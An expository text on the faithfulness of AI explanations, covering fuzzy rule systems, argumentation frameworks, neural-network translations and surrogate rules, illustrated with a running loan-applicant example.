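A common safeguard is a strong fuzzy partition, in which the degrees of all the words for an input add up to 1 at every value. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports the argument that such partitions guarantee many of the conditions for readable sets, including that readers can tell the sets apart and that every value has a word. But a word's meaning can still change. For example, the degrees of "low" and "high" debt still add up to 1 everywhere after the shift from 30–50% to 10–30%.

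Strong partitions do not make the rules sensible either. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) describes a system for Dutch inspectors that predicts which ships will soon be scrapped. Its designers used strong partitions and made readability their main goal, but training still produced a rule that a ship's length is low if its overall length is large and its length between two reference points on the hull is medium. In this rule, "low" only labels one end of a scale whose meaning came from training.

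The ship model has 15 inputs with three words for each, so a full set of rules would have $3^{15}$, or about 14.3 million, members. The designers cut this to 507 by arranging small fuzzy systems in layers, so that one combines the length measurements, another combines length with capacity and tonnage, and so on. The explanation of one decision lists seven rules, one from each small system, but they do not form a consistent chain. One rule concludes that propulsion power is high, but the rule in the next layer that uses this result has the condition "propulsion power is medium". This is probably because each layer passes on a number, which the next layer labels again with its own curves.

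The designers shortened the explanation by removing the inputs with low scores under SHAP, an attribution method. In the shortest version, the final rule has conditions on ship type, age, length and engine power. The model's final rule has conditions on type, age, size and propulsion, so the model does not contain the printed rule. The paper says this version accounts for 85% of the decision, but that figure is a share of the SHAP scores and does not measure the fidelity of the shortened rules.

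### Long rules, weights and formulas

Long rules have a further problem when the system multiplies degrees. If a case meets each of a rule's 12 conditions to the degree 0.9, the rule fires at only $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. A rule with a single condition that is half met fires more strongly, at 0.5. Someone who sees only the words would expect the opposite, since the case fits every condition of the long rule so well.

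Rules can also have weights. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes a classifier that multiplies each rule's strength by a learned weight. If the bank's refusal rule had a weight of 0.8 and the others a weight of 1, its strength would fall to 0.45 and the long-job rule would win. The classifier can also select the same condition twice for one rule, which squares its degree. "Debt is high" would then count as 0.5625 instead of 0.75, and a printout that removed the apparent repetition would no longer match the calculation. Printing the final strength beside each rule would show all of these effects.

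When the conclusion is a formula, the reader can no longer tell from the words which outcome a rule supports. Suppose the bank's refusal rule becomes "if debt is high and income is low, the score is 0.4 plus 0.01 for each thousand of income". The condition still reads like a reason to refuse, but the formula gives the applicant a score of 0.7, which favours approval.

*Fuzzy Knowledge Distillation from High-Order TSK to Low-Order TSK* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes TSK systems by the formulas in their rules. The conclusion of a zero-order rule is a constant. A first-order rule adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, and a high-order rule also uses powers and products of the inputs. For the bank's three inputs, a first-order rule has 4 coefficients and a full third-order rule has 20. For 15 inputs, the numbers are 16 and 816. High-order systems need fewer rules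 to perform well, so a short list of rules may contain long formulas. The paper uses a third-order system to train a first-order one, whose formulas can explain the bank's decisions if the bank uses it to make them, but which is only a surrogate if the bank keeps deciding with the third-order system.

Rizzo and colleagues treat first-order formulas like linear regression, so they require the inputs to be normalised. A coefficient for income in thousands can't be compared with one for years in the job until both inputs are on the same scale. They also warn that transforming the inputs, for example by taking logarithms, can make a model harder to interpret.

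### How many ordinary rules a fuzzy system contains

Every applicant ends up approved or refused, so a fuzzy classifier must draw a boundary between the two. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues express that boundary as crisp rules, whose conditions are either met or not. Their method covers only winner-takes-all systems. It divides the possible cases into regions according to which rules have a firing strength above zero. If the rules that fire in a region disagree, it adds a crisp condition that compares their strengths.

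Our applicant is in the region where all three of the bank's rules fire: debts between 30% and 50%, income under 45 thousand and more than 1 year in the job. If $d$, $i$ and $j$ are an applicant's debts, income and time in the job, the crisp rule for refusal in this region is

$$\text{refuse if}\quad \mu_{\text{high}}(d)\,\mu_{\text{low}}(i) \;\geq\; \max\big(\mu_{\text{long}}(j),\, \mu_{\text{low}}(d)\big).$$

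For her, the left side is 0.5625 and the right side is 0.5. The translation reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly, but the reader still needs the membership functions to apply it.

Mapping the regions also reveals gaps where no rule fires, so the system gives neither a decision nor an explanation. An applicant with debts of 60%, an income of 50 thousand and six months in the job falls into such a gap. The debts are fully high, but the income is not low to any degree, so the refusal rule does not fire. The approving rules do not fire either, because the time in the job is not long and the debts are not low.

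A system of $N$ fuzzy rules can turn into as many as $N \cdot 2^{N-1}$ crisp rules, which is 12 for three fuzzy rules and 5,120 for ten. In the experiments of Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues, a classifier with 10 fuzzy rules for recognising vehicles became 1,024 crisp rules, and one with 5 fuzzy rules, trained on 690 Australian credit applications, became 63. When every crisp rule had to consist of simple ranges, such as debts between 30% and 50%, those 63 became 1,399. On the same data, a standard algorithm for learning crisp rules produced only 4 rules and was slightly more accurate, at 86% against 82%.

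A short list of fuzzy rules is therefore poor evidence that a system is simple. Another classifier in the experiments also had 5 fuzzy rules but translated into only 16 crisp ones. The number of rules matters most to someone who has to check the whole system, such as a regulator. Our applicant needs only the rule for her own region.

Turning the result back into words can reintroduce errors. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues summarise one of their translations in plain language and assign the cases in one region to class 1, but their crisp rule for that region gives class 2.

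### Telling the applicant what to change

A factual explanation gives the reasons for the actual decision, and a counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different one. Suppose the bank uses winner-takes-all inference and has refused the applicant. The factual explanation is that her debt is high and her income is low. The counterfactual explanation describes a change that would let an approving rule win.

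Stepin and colleagues' method compares the case with every rule that has a different conclusion and picks the rule whose conditions differ least from it. For a fuzzy system, it first turns each degree into yes or no, with 0.5 or more counting as yes. For a beer that their decision tree had classified as a Belgian strong ale, the method produced the text "It would have been Stout if strength were standard".

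Rounding the degrees can remove the information that decided the case. The applicant's job is long to degree 0.5, which rounds to yes, so she already seems to meet the only condition of the closest approving rule, the long-job rule. The method would find nothing for her to change, although she was refused because 0.5 is less than 0.5625.

The numbers give her better advice. Any one of these changes would be enough:

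- reducing her debts from 45% to 43% of her income
- raising her income from 30 to 32 thousand
- staying in her job for another four months

None of these changes would alter the words that describe her, since her debt would still be more high than low and her income would still be low to a degree of at least 0.65. An explanation limited to words cannot express changes this small.

Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi do give the amount by which each input should change. Their method finds the most similar rule with the desired conclusion, then moves each input to the value that best fits the word in that rule. The changes are usually larger than necessary. For the long-job rule, the best fit starts at 5 years, so the applicant would hear that she needs two more years, when four more months would be enough.

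They also limit their rules to inputs that appear from the data to be causally connected with the outcome, arguing that changing any other input would have no effect. But if a system's rules use an input, changing it can change the system's decision, even if it would not change the outcome in the world. For example, if a bank's rules include postcode, moving house can change the decision even though postcodes do not cause defaults, so a faithful explanation has to mention postcode.

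In tests on 100 iris flowers, every change that the method proposed produced the desired class. But the paper's worked example contains a mistake. Its advice is to increase one flower's petal length by 0.0151 and its petal width by 0.0029, on scales from 0 to 1, while the example's own target values require increases of about 0.77 and 0.66. Running the altered case through the system before sending out the explanation would catch an error like this.

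## Explaining a decision by arguments for and against it

The bank's fuzzy rules conflicted, and their wording did not show which side would prevail. An argumentation framework models that conflict as attacks and supports between arguments, and uses a fixed method, called the semantics, to work out the result. The applicant can then see both sides of her case, but the explanation is faithful only if the system used those arguments and that method to reach its decision.

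### Which arguments survive

In the simplest frameworks, arguments can only attack each other. For example, one argument about a loan applicant might be "her debts are heavy, so refuse her" and another "she has had steady work for 3 years, so her debts are no reason to refuse her". The job argument attacks the debt argument. A widely used method, the grounded semantics, accepts every unattacked argument, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this with the remaining arguments. Here it accepts the job argument and rejects the debt argument, so the bank has no reason left to refuse the loan.

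If the bank also learns that her contract ends next month, it has a third argument, which attacks the job argument. Nothing attacks the contract argument, so the method accepts it and rejects the job argument. That leaves no accepted argument against the debt argument, so the bank refuses her. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn such a result into a short dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. Through such a dialogue, the applicant might learn that the bank refused her because of her debts, and that her steady work would have countered that reason if her contract were not about to end.

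Some graphs have no such clear result. If two credit reports contradict each other, each attacks the other, and the bank accepts neither under the grounded semantics. Under the preferred semantics, another standard method, the bank can accept either report but not both. An explanation therefore has to include the method as well as the arguments, just as an explanation of a fuzzy system has to include how the rules combine.

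### How strong each argument is

In a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a numerical strength instead of a yes-or-no status. Each argument starts with a base score, usually from 0 to 1, which is its strength independent of the other arguments. The semantics then raises or lowers this score according to the argument's supporters and attackers.

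For our applicant, let "approve the loan" have a base score of 0.5. "Debt is high" and "income is low" attack it, each with a strength of 0.75, and "job is long" supports it with a strength of 0.5. These are the degrees from the fuzzy system. A common semantics called DF-QuAD first combines the attackers' strengths $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ into a single number,

$$v_a = 1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_n),$$

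and combines the supporters into $v_s$ in the same way. If $v_0$ is the base score, the final strength is

$$\begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \geq v_s,\\ v_0 + (1-v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a. \end{cases}$$

The two attackers have a combined strength of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.9375, and the single supporter's strength stays at 0.5. Approval drops from 0.5 to 0.28, so a bank that requires at least 0.5 refuses her.

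This formula can leave an argument in the graph that has no effect. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, points out that an argument with an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 always ends at its base score, no matter what else attacks or supports it. For an applicant with debts of 50% and 5 years in the job, approval therefore stays at 0.5 whether the income is 10 thousand or 100 thousand. If the bank printed the whole graph for such an applicant with a low income, it would list "income is low" as an argument against the loan, even though it had no effect. Unnecessary conditions on a decision tree's path cause the same problem.

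### A graph that decides and a graph drawn afterwards

In their survey, Čyras and colleagues divide work on argumentation-based explanation by whether the argument graph is the system itself or represents some other system.

In an intrinsic approach, the system decides by argumentation. One film recommender in the survey does not recommend *Hulk* to a user called Ana because an argument against the film attacks the argument for it and is itself undefeated. Showing her those two arguments is faithful, as a trace of rules is, because the explanation and the decision come from the same structure.

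Other explanations translate a system that doesn't itself use arguments into arguments and attacks. The survey calls an exact translation complete. In one scheduling system, each assignment of a job to a machine becomes an argument, and the constraints on a good schedule become attacks. A schedule breaks a constraint exactly when two of its arguments conflict, so the attack between them shows what is wrong, for instance that swapping two jobs between machines would save time. Someone has to prove that the translation is exact, but one proof covers every schedule.

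Approximate translations have no such proof. One method extracts rules from several neural networks and builds arguments from them, so any error in the extraction carries over into the arguments. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) includes the network's intermediate components in the graph as well as its inputs and outputs. The survey still classes this approach as approximate. A graph with more layers looks more like the network, but researchers still have to test whether its attacks and supports match what the network computes.

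### Reading a neuron as an argument

An exact translation exists for one common kind of neural network, the feed-forward network. In this kind of network, numbers pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output, without loops. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. Potyka uses the logistic function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1.

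He treats every neuron as an argument and its output as the argument's strength. A connection with a negative weight is an attack and one with a positive weight is a support. The bias gives the base score $\beta$. If the incoming strengths are $s_i$ and the weights are $w_i$, the strength of the argument is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} + \sum_i w_i s_i.$$

This is exactly the calculation the neuron performs. A base score of 0.5 corresponds to a bias of 0.

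Take a network with a single neuron, "approve the loan", with a bias of 0. "High debt" has a strength of 0.75 and a weight of −2, "low income" has 0.75 and −1, and "long job" has 0.5 and +2. The sum is

$$z = -2 \times 0.75 - 1 \times 0.75 + 2 \times 0.5 = -1.25,$$

and the logistic function turns this into 0.22. The bank refuses the loan. We can find out how much each argument mattered by leaving it out and repeating the calculation.

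| Argument left out | Sum | Strength of approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.25 | 0.22 | Refuse |
| High debt | 0.25 | 0.56 | Approve |
| Low income | −0.50 | 0.38 | Refuse |
| Long job | −2.25 | 0.10 | Refuse |

Her debts made the difference. Her low income counted against her too, but she would have been short of approval without it.

The choice of semantics can also make an explanation unfaithful even when the graph gives the right decision. If we drew the same three arguments without their weights and used DF-QuAD, approval would score 0.28, which is also a refusal. But leaving out the debt argument would raise approval only to 0.38, which is still a refusal, so we would wrongly tell the applicant that the bank would have refused her regardless of her debts.

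The result for one neuron extends to the whole network because, without loops, we can compute the arguments' strengths layer by layer, just as the network computes its output. Potyka also checks that "attack" and "support" keep their ordinary meaning. With weights of −1 and +1, for example, a new attacker can never make an argument stronger. The semantics meets almost all of the 14 such conditions he takes from the argumentation literature. It falls short only in that the strength of an argument with a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change.

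An exact translation does not make a large network understandable. "High debt" and "long job" mean something because they are inputs that the bank chose, but hidden neurons have no names. If a network has 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the graph has 2,000 hidden arguments and 190,000 attacks and supports among them. Telling the applicant that argument 57 in layer 3 attacks argument 12 in layer 4 would be accurate but would not help her. Potyka concedes that such networks remain hard to understand because of their size and density.

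### From thousands of neurons to a smaller graph

*SpArX* (2023) addresses the problem of size by shrinking the network before translating it. Its four-step method is designed to preserve what happens in the hidden layers as well as the outputs.

1. Run a set of cases through the network and record the output of every hidden neuron.
2. Within each hidden layer, put neurons with similar outputs into the same cluster.
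3. Replace each cluster with one neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are the averages for the cluster, and its outgoing weights are the sums.
4. Read the smaller network as an argument graph, using Potyka's translation.

The fourth step is exact, so all the error comes from merging the neurons. Suppose two hidden neurons have outputs of 0.8 and 0.7 for our applicant and connect to approval with weights of −1.5 and −0.5. Together they contribute −1.55 to the sum. If they receive the same inputs, the merged neuron has an output of about 0.75 and a weight of −2, so it contributes about −1.5. The applicant's result hardly changes, and her graph has one fewer argument.

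Two measures track what the merging loses. Write $O_x(v)$ for the output of neuron $v$ on case $x$ in the original network, and $O'_x$ for outputs in the merged one. Input-output unfaithfulness compares the final results:

$$\sum_{x}\;\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{output layer}} \big(O_x(v) - O'_x(v)\big)^2.$$

Structural unfaithfulness compares each hidden neuron with the cluster $C$ that has replaced it:

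$$\sum_{x}\;\sum_{C}\;\sum_{v \in C} \big(O_x(v) - O'_x(C)\big)^2.$$

When explaining a single decision, both measures give more weight to cases similar to the one being explained. The input-output measure is a graded form of fidelity. The structural measure is closer to faithfulness because it depends on what happens inside the network. Our two merged neurons add 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 to the structural measure.

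But the structural measure compares only the outputs of neurons and ignores the connections between them. If the two outgoing weights are changed to +2 and −2, one neuron supports approval and the other attacks it, with a joint contribution of 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2. The merged neuron's weight is the sum of the two weights, 0, so the smaller graph shows no connection. The structural error is still 0.005, even though the graph no longer shows that one neuron supported the loan and the other attacked it.

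### Merging one layer at a time

The original method clusters every layer using outputs from the full network. But merging the first layer slightly changes the numbers the second layer receives, and small errors can build up. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, merge one layer, recalculate the outputs that reach the next layer, and only then choose the next clusters. They tested this on records of 569 breast tumours, each with 30 measurements, and compressed the networks by 80%. For networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, the errors over the whole dataset were as follows.

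| Hidden layers | Input-output error, all at once | Input-output error, layer by layer | Structural error, all at once | Structural error, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
| 10 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
| 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |

The outputs improved by 8% to 59%, but the structural error fell by only 6% or 7%. (Kim and Lee report the improvement from 0.0131 to 0.0104 as 26% because they divide by the new value; dividing by the old value gives 21%.) In some of the wider networks, the two methods had the same input-output error to four decimal places. For explanations of single cases, the structural error of the 20-layer network with 100 neurons per layer rose slightly, from 0.5459 to 0.5517. On this one dataset, the refinement improved fidelity more than it improved the match to the hidden structure that the explanation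 is supposed to reveal.

The smaller graphs are also still large. Removing 80% of the neurons from 20 layers of 100 leaves 400 arguments. Kim and Lee measure complexity by multiplying the numbers of clusters in all the hidden layers, which gives the number of routes an influence can take through them. Twenty layers of 20 clusters have about $10^{26}$ routes. Someone also has to label each cluster by looking at which inputs affect it most, and the label can be wrong even if the graph is right.

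### The arguments survive better than the attacks

Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, checked whether the same arguments and edges matter in the original graph and the merged one. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers on four datasets, including records of COMPAS scores, and calculated two kinds of score. An argument's score measures how sensitive the output is to that argument's base score. An edge's score measures how much one attack or support contributes, averaged over many combinations of the others. They then compared the score of each merged cluster or edge with the average score of the original arguments or edges it combines.

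The scores for arguments were fairly stable. After 80% of the neurons were removed, between 59% and 73% of the ten most important arguments were still in the top ten, depending on the dataset. For the ten most important edges, the share averaged 36% and ranged from 23% to 62% across all datasets and levels of merging. The most important edge often dropped out of the top ten.

The edges make the explanation an argument rather than a list of factors. The statement that the applicant's steady job weakened the case against her, for example, describes an attack, and merging damages this kind of claim most. Some of the damage could come from how the comparison was made. Peacock and colleagues used a plain average of the original edge scores, and they suggest that a weighted average closer to the one used in merging might preserve more. The networks in the edge experiment were also tiny, with at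 most 10 neurons in a layer, because the scores take so long to calculate.

Both kinds of score omit the weights on attacks and supports, and this can matter more than the merging. With weights of −1 and +1 in the loan neuron, the applicant's approval would be 0.27 instead of 0.22, so the decision would be the same. But leaving out the debt argument would raise her approval only to 0.44, so it would appear that she would be refused a loan even without her debts. Anyone who uses these scores to explain a network should calculate them with the network's own weights.

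### What would have to change

The applicant may care more about what would make the losing arguments win than about which arguments lost. In an attack graph, removing a single argument can be enough. If her employer extended her contract, the contract argument would disappear, the job argument would survive, and the bank would approve her. In a weighted graph, the explanation has to give how much an argument's weight would need to change.

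In the contestability explanation, a 2025 method described by Peacock and colleagues, a program adjusts the weights on the attacks and supports step by step until an argument reaches a desired strength. In the loan neuron, changing the weight of "high debt" from −2 to about −0.33 would be enough. This is useful to someone who suspects that the bank treats debt too harshly, because it shows how much the bank would have to change its policy. It does not directly help the applicant, who cannot change the weights.

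She needs to know which of her own numbers to change. With the current weights, approval reaches 0.5 if "high debt" falls from 0.75 to 0.125, which means reducing her debts from 45% to 32.5% of her income. No increase in her income or her years in the job would be enough by itself. She could not have learned this from the table of left-out arguments, which shows what happens when an argument is removed but not how far it has to weaken.

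Changes found on a merged graph rarely carry over to the full network. Peacock and colleagues took the new weights that produced the desired result in the smaller graph and divided them equally among the original connections. The full network reached the desired result in only 2% to 21% of cases, although it usually came closer than before. They suspect the equal division caused the failures. The transferred weights were still a good starting point for a search on the full network. For larger networks with 80% or 90% of the neurons merged away, starting from these weights cut the average running time by 43% to 87%. A bank could likewise use the smaller graph to find a promising change quickly, provided it tested the change on the full network before telling the applicant.

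### Two programs arguing about an image

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her usually wants to know why it refused her rather than approved her. An explanation that answers this kind of question is contrastive. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) produce contrastive explanations for networks that classify images. If the network's top answer for a photograph is "cat" and its runner-up is "dog", two programs collect features from the image, one in favour of "cat" and the other in favour of "dog".

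The programs take turns adding one visual feature to a shared graph. The other program then calculates whether that feature raises or lowers its own confidence in the top answer, and records the feature as a support or an attack. The two can record the same feature differently, which Kori and colleagues compare to a disagreement about whether pineapple is a reason to eat at a pizzeria. The exchange stops when both programs favour the same side or when new features add little information.

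No such debate takes place in the image classifier itself. The two programs learned through rewards which features to choose, and those features come from a surrogate of the classifier. Kori and colleagues report that their debates are more faithful than conventional explanations. Their "completeness" is fidelity, the share of images for which the surrogate, given only what came up in the debate, chooses the same class as the classifier. Their "correctness" is the share for which the surrogate gives the true class, which is accuracy.

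An unfaithful explanation can score higher on accuracy than a faithful one. Kori and colleagues deliberately trained some of the classifiers in their experiments on partly wrong labels, and one of these was right about only 39% of the images. A surrogate that copied it perfectly would also score 39% for correctness, while one that corrected its mistakes would score higher. Two further measures, how often the programs end in agreement and how often the opponent switches to the top answer, describe the debate rather than the classifier. High fidelity would show that the features in the debate are enough to predict the classifier's answer, but the classifier could still have used other features, as the bank used income when the surrogate used postcodes.

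### When a language model supplies the arguments

A large language model can write reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not have produced it. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) try to solve this problem by computing the answer from arguments the model writes. The model writes arguments for and against a claim, can add further arguments for and against those, and gives each argument a base score. An ordinary program then calculates the strength of the claim with DF-QuAD and labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

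The paper's example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model produces a supporting argument that the works were once controversial, scored 0.85, and an attacking argument that precise historical records are not available, scored 0.70. If the claim starts at 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the label is "true". The paper's illustration shows 0.75, which the formula would give only if the claim started at about 0.71.

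Freedman and colleagues compare the graph to the rules of a decision tree and call the resulting explanations faithful. They are right about the last step of the process, because the answer follows from the arguments and scores by a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. In their tests on three sets of claims adapted from existing question collections, the method performed about as well as asking the model directly or asking it to reason step by step, so the transparency seems to have come with little loss of accuracy.

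The calculation also lets people challenge a decision. If a loan officer thinks the model has scored an argument about the applicant's debts too highly, the officer can lower the score or add an attack on the argument, and see exactly how the result changes. Freedman and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that interventions have a measurable effect. In DF-QuAD, however, adding another argument does nothing if the claim already has an attacker and a supporter at full strength. The developers could avoid this by keeping all scores below 1.

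The scores are harder to defend. If the model had given the supporting argument 0.65 instead of 0.85, the claim about Kepler would have ended at 0.475 and the label would have been "false". The graph does not explain why the score was 0.85. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective and propose to judge them by whether they lead to correct labels. This tests whether the scores are useful, but a useful score may not reflect the argument it belongs to. *MArgE* (2025) introduces a method that combines arguments from several language models, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them but does not reveal where a score came from.

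An explanation built from scored arguments can omit something that influenced the scores. Suppose the bank gives a language model the applicant's whole application, including her postcode. The model writes sensible arguments about her debts, income and job, but gives "her debts are heavy" a score of 0.9, when it would have given 0.6 to someone with the same debts in a richer district. Every argument in the graph is reasonable and the arithmetic is correct, but the explanation doesn't mention the postcode. The bank can check for this influence by changing only the postcode, running the model several times on each version, and comparing the scores.

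## Approximating a neural network with readable rules, or replacing it

An argument graph that copies a neural network keeps the hidden neurons, which have no names. A surrogate leaves them out and describes only which inputs lead to which outputs. It is usually a decision tree or a list of rules, so the bank can write a letter from it as it would from its own rules. But the network still makes the decision, so the letter is only as accurate as the surrogate's approximation of the network.

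### Training a tree on the network's outputs

Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 past applicants. It can build a surrogate in four steps.

1. Run all the applicants through the network and record whether it approves or refuses each one.
2. Set 2,000 of them aside.
3. Train a small decision tree on the other 8,000, using the network's decisions as the correct answers.
4. Compare the tree's decisions with the network's on the 2,000.

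If the tree and the network agree on 1,880 of the 2,000 applicants, the tree's fidelity is 94%. Step 4 uses fresh applicants because a large enough tree can memorise the 8,000 it was trained on. Step 3 uses the network's decisions rather than actual repayments because the tree is meant to copy the network, including its mistakes. If the network refuses someone who would have repaid, the tree should refuse that person too.

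For our applicant, the tree might give debts over 40% of income and an income under 35 thousand as the reasons for refusal. Before sending the letter, the bank should check that the tree, like the network, refuses her, since their decisions differ for 6% of applicants.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996), an early method of this kind, addresses a weakness in step 3. Each test in a tree divides the applicants into smaller groups, so the lower branches have few left to learn from. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) describes how TREPAN generates new cases that meet all the conditions on a branch and runs them through the network. If only 12 of the bank's applicants have heavy debts, a low income and a long time in the job, TREPAN can invent hundreds more. This works only for a surrogate, because the network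 can label any invented applicant, but nobody knows whether that applicant would have repaid.

TREPAN also calculates which node $n$ of the tree to extend next, by finding the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that 40% of applicants reach, with a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.02. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03, so TREPAN extends that one first. Its tests can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which packs several ordinary tests into one but takes more effort to read.

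### A rule for one applicant

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, does not try to copy the whole network. It looks for a short rule that covers one case and nearly always gives the network's decision. If $f$ is the network, $x$ the applicant and $z$ a randomly drawn case, a set of conditions $A$ has

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ meets } A).$$

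The search can start with no conditions and add them one at a time. Suppose the method keeps our applicant's heavy debts fixed, varies her other inputs 1,000 times, and finds that the network refuses 800 of the variations, a precision of about 80%. If the method also fixes her low income, the network might refuse 970 of 1,000. That passes a target of 95%, so the search stops with the conditions "debts over 40% and income under 35 thousand".

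This rule allows up to 5% exceptions, whereas a sufficient reason would allow none. The bank should include the figure in the letter, as in "our system refuses at least 95% of people with these debts and this income", because the applicant would otherwise take the rule for a guarantee. The percentage also depends on how the method varies the other inputs, since a different mix of invented applicants would give a different precision.

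### Taking the network apart

TREPAN and Anchors use only the network's inputs and outputs, while decompositional methods use its weights. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) takes the decompositional approach to produce a list of rules whose output matches the network's on every possible input.

The method relies on the most common activation function, ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Within any group of cases where the same neurons are above 0, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. So the method finds those groups and works out the decision in each.

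Take a small network for our bank. Let $D$ be 1 if debts are over 40% of income, $J$ be 1 if the applicant has been in the job for at least 5 years, and $I$ be 1 if income is under 35 thousand. Otherwise they are 0. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2D + I - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 2J - D),$$

and it refuses the loan if $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ is above 0.

The method starts with the hidden neurons. $h_1$ equals $1 + I$ if debts are over 40%, and 0 otherwise. $h_2$ equals $2 - D$ if the job is long, and 0 otherwise. It then combines these conditions and substitutes the results into the final sum.

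| Debts | Time in job | Final sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | Under 5 years | $0.5 + I$ | Refuse |
| Over 40% | 5 years or more | $I - 0.5$ | Refuse if income is under 35 thousand, otherwise approve |
| 40% or less | Any | Below 0 | Approve |

Our applicant is in the top row, where the network refuses everyone whatever their income. The weights did not make this obvious.

The postcode surrogate matched its bank only on real applicants. The rules in this table match the network on all eight combinations of inputs, so they can't replace an input the network uses with one it doesn't. Like the paths of a decision tree, they can still contain unnecessary conditions, such as one on time in the job for someone with heavy debts and a low income. Lal and Mithal's method has this flaw because it always considers the inputs in a fixed order, and they name it as something to improve.

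A complete match takes many rules. Lal and Mithal sorted every numerical input into three ranges and tested networks with only nine hidden neurons on four public datasets. They then shortened each rule list by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training case. For comparison, they also trained a surrogate tree with a simplified version of TREPAN that generated no new cases.

| Dataset | Rules for a complete match | Rules in the shortened list | Fidelity of the shortened list | Fidelity of the surrogate tree |
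|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

On Adult Income, a set of census records used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, the complete list has seven times as many rules as the training data has distinct high earners. About 96% of the rules describe kinds of people who don't appear in that data, and dropping them lowers fidelity by less than one point. On Cars, dropping just 19 rules lowers fidelity by 5.5 points. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the bank can safely cut.

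Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity on the cases that the network got wrong. The surrogate tree's fidelity fell from 94.9% to 85.5% on Adult Income and from 95.1% to 38.5% on Cars. The 38.5% may reflect just 5 cases out of 13, so it could easily have come out differently. We should expect a drop, because mistakes often come from odd patterns in the network that a small tree smooths over. The drop matters because people whom the network has wrongly refused have the most to gain from an accurate explanation. The bank should report the surrogate's fidelity on known mistakes separately.

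### Fuzzy rules on thirteen datasets

A surrogate can also consist of fuzzy rules. In *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, Tekin (2026) used a five-step method to extract such rules from neural networks and three other kinds of black box, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

1. For each input, train a tree that uses only that input to predict the black box's decisions. The tree has at most three leaves, so its limits divide the input into up to three ranges.
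2. Centre the words "low", "medium" and "high" on the middles of these ranges.
3. Keep the four to seven inputs that are most informative about the decisions.
4. Turn every combination of words into a candidate rule. The conclusion is the decision that the black box gives most often to cases that fit the words, counting each case by how well it fits.
5. Discard the weak rules and remove conditions that make little difference.

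All the rules that fire on a new case vote on it, and each vote is weighted by the rule's firing strength and by how consistently the black box gave that rule's decision.

The new idea here is to place the words where the black box's decisions change, but the match is only approximate. Suppose debts range from 0% to 80% of income, and the decisions change at 28% and 42%. The centres of the three ranges are then 14%, 35% and 61%. Our applicant's debts of 45% are past the last change, but they count as "medium" to the degree 0.62 and "high" only to the degree 0.38. "High" becomes the stronger label only above 48%, halfway between the two centres. The switch would happen at 42% only if the ranges on either side were equally wide.

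Tekin compared the method with surrogate trees on 12 classification datasets and one regression dataset, and ran further tests outside these 13 datasets.

| Measure | Fuzzy rules | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fidelity, 12 classification datasets | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Mean number of rules or leaves, all 13 datasets | 175.8 | 17.3 |
| Mean number of conditions per rule, all 13 datasets | 3.61 | 3.96 |
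| California Housing ($R^2$) | 0.422 | 0.840 |
| Artificial data where only a combination of two inputs matters (fidelity) | 73.6% | 83.9% |

For classification, a statistical test supported treating the two methods as equivalent, meaning that their mean fidelities differ by less than five points. A bank might not accept that margin, because five points is 500 applicants in 10,000, but the measured difference was only 1.1 points. The fuzzy method needed ten times as many rules to achieve this result.

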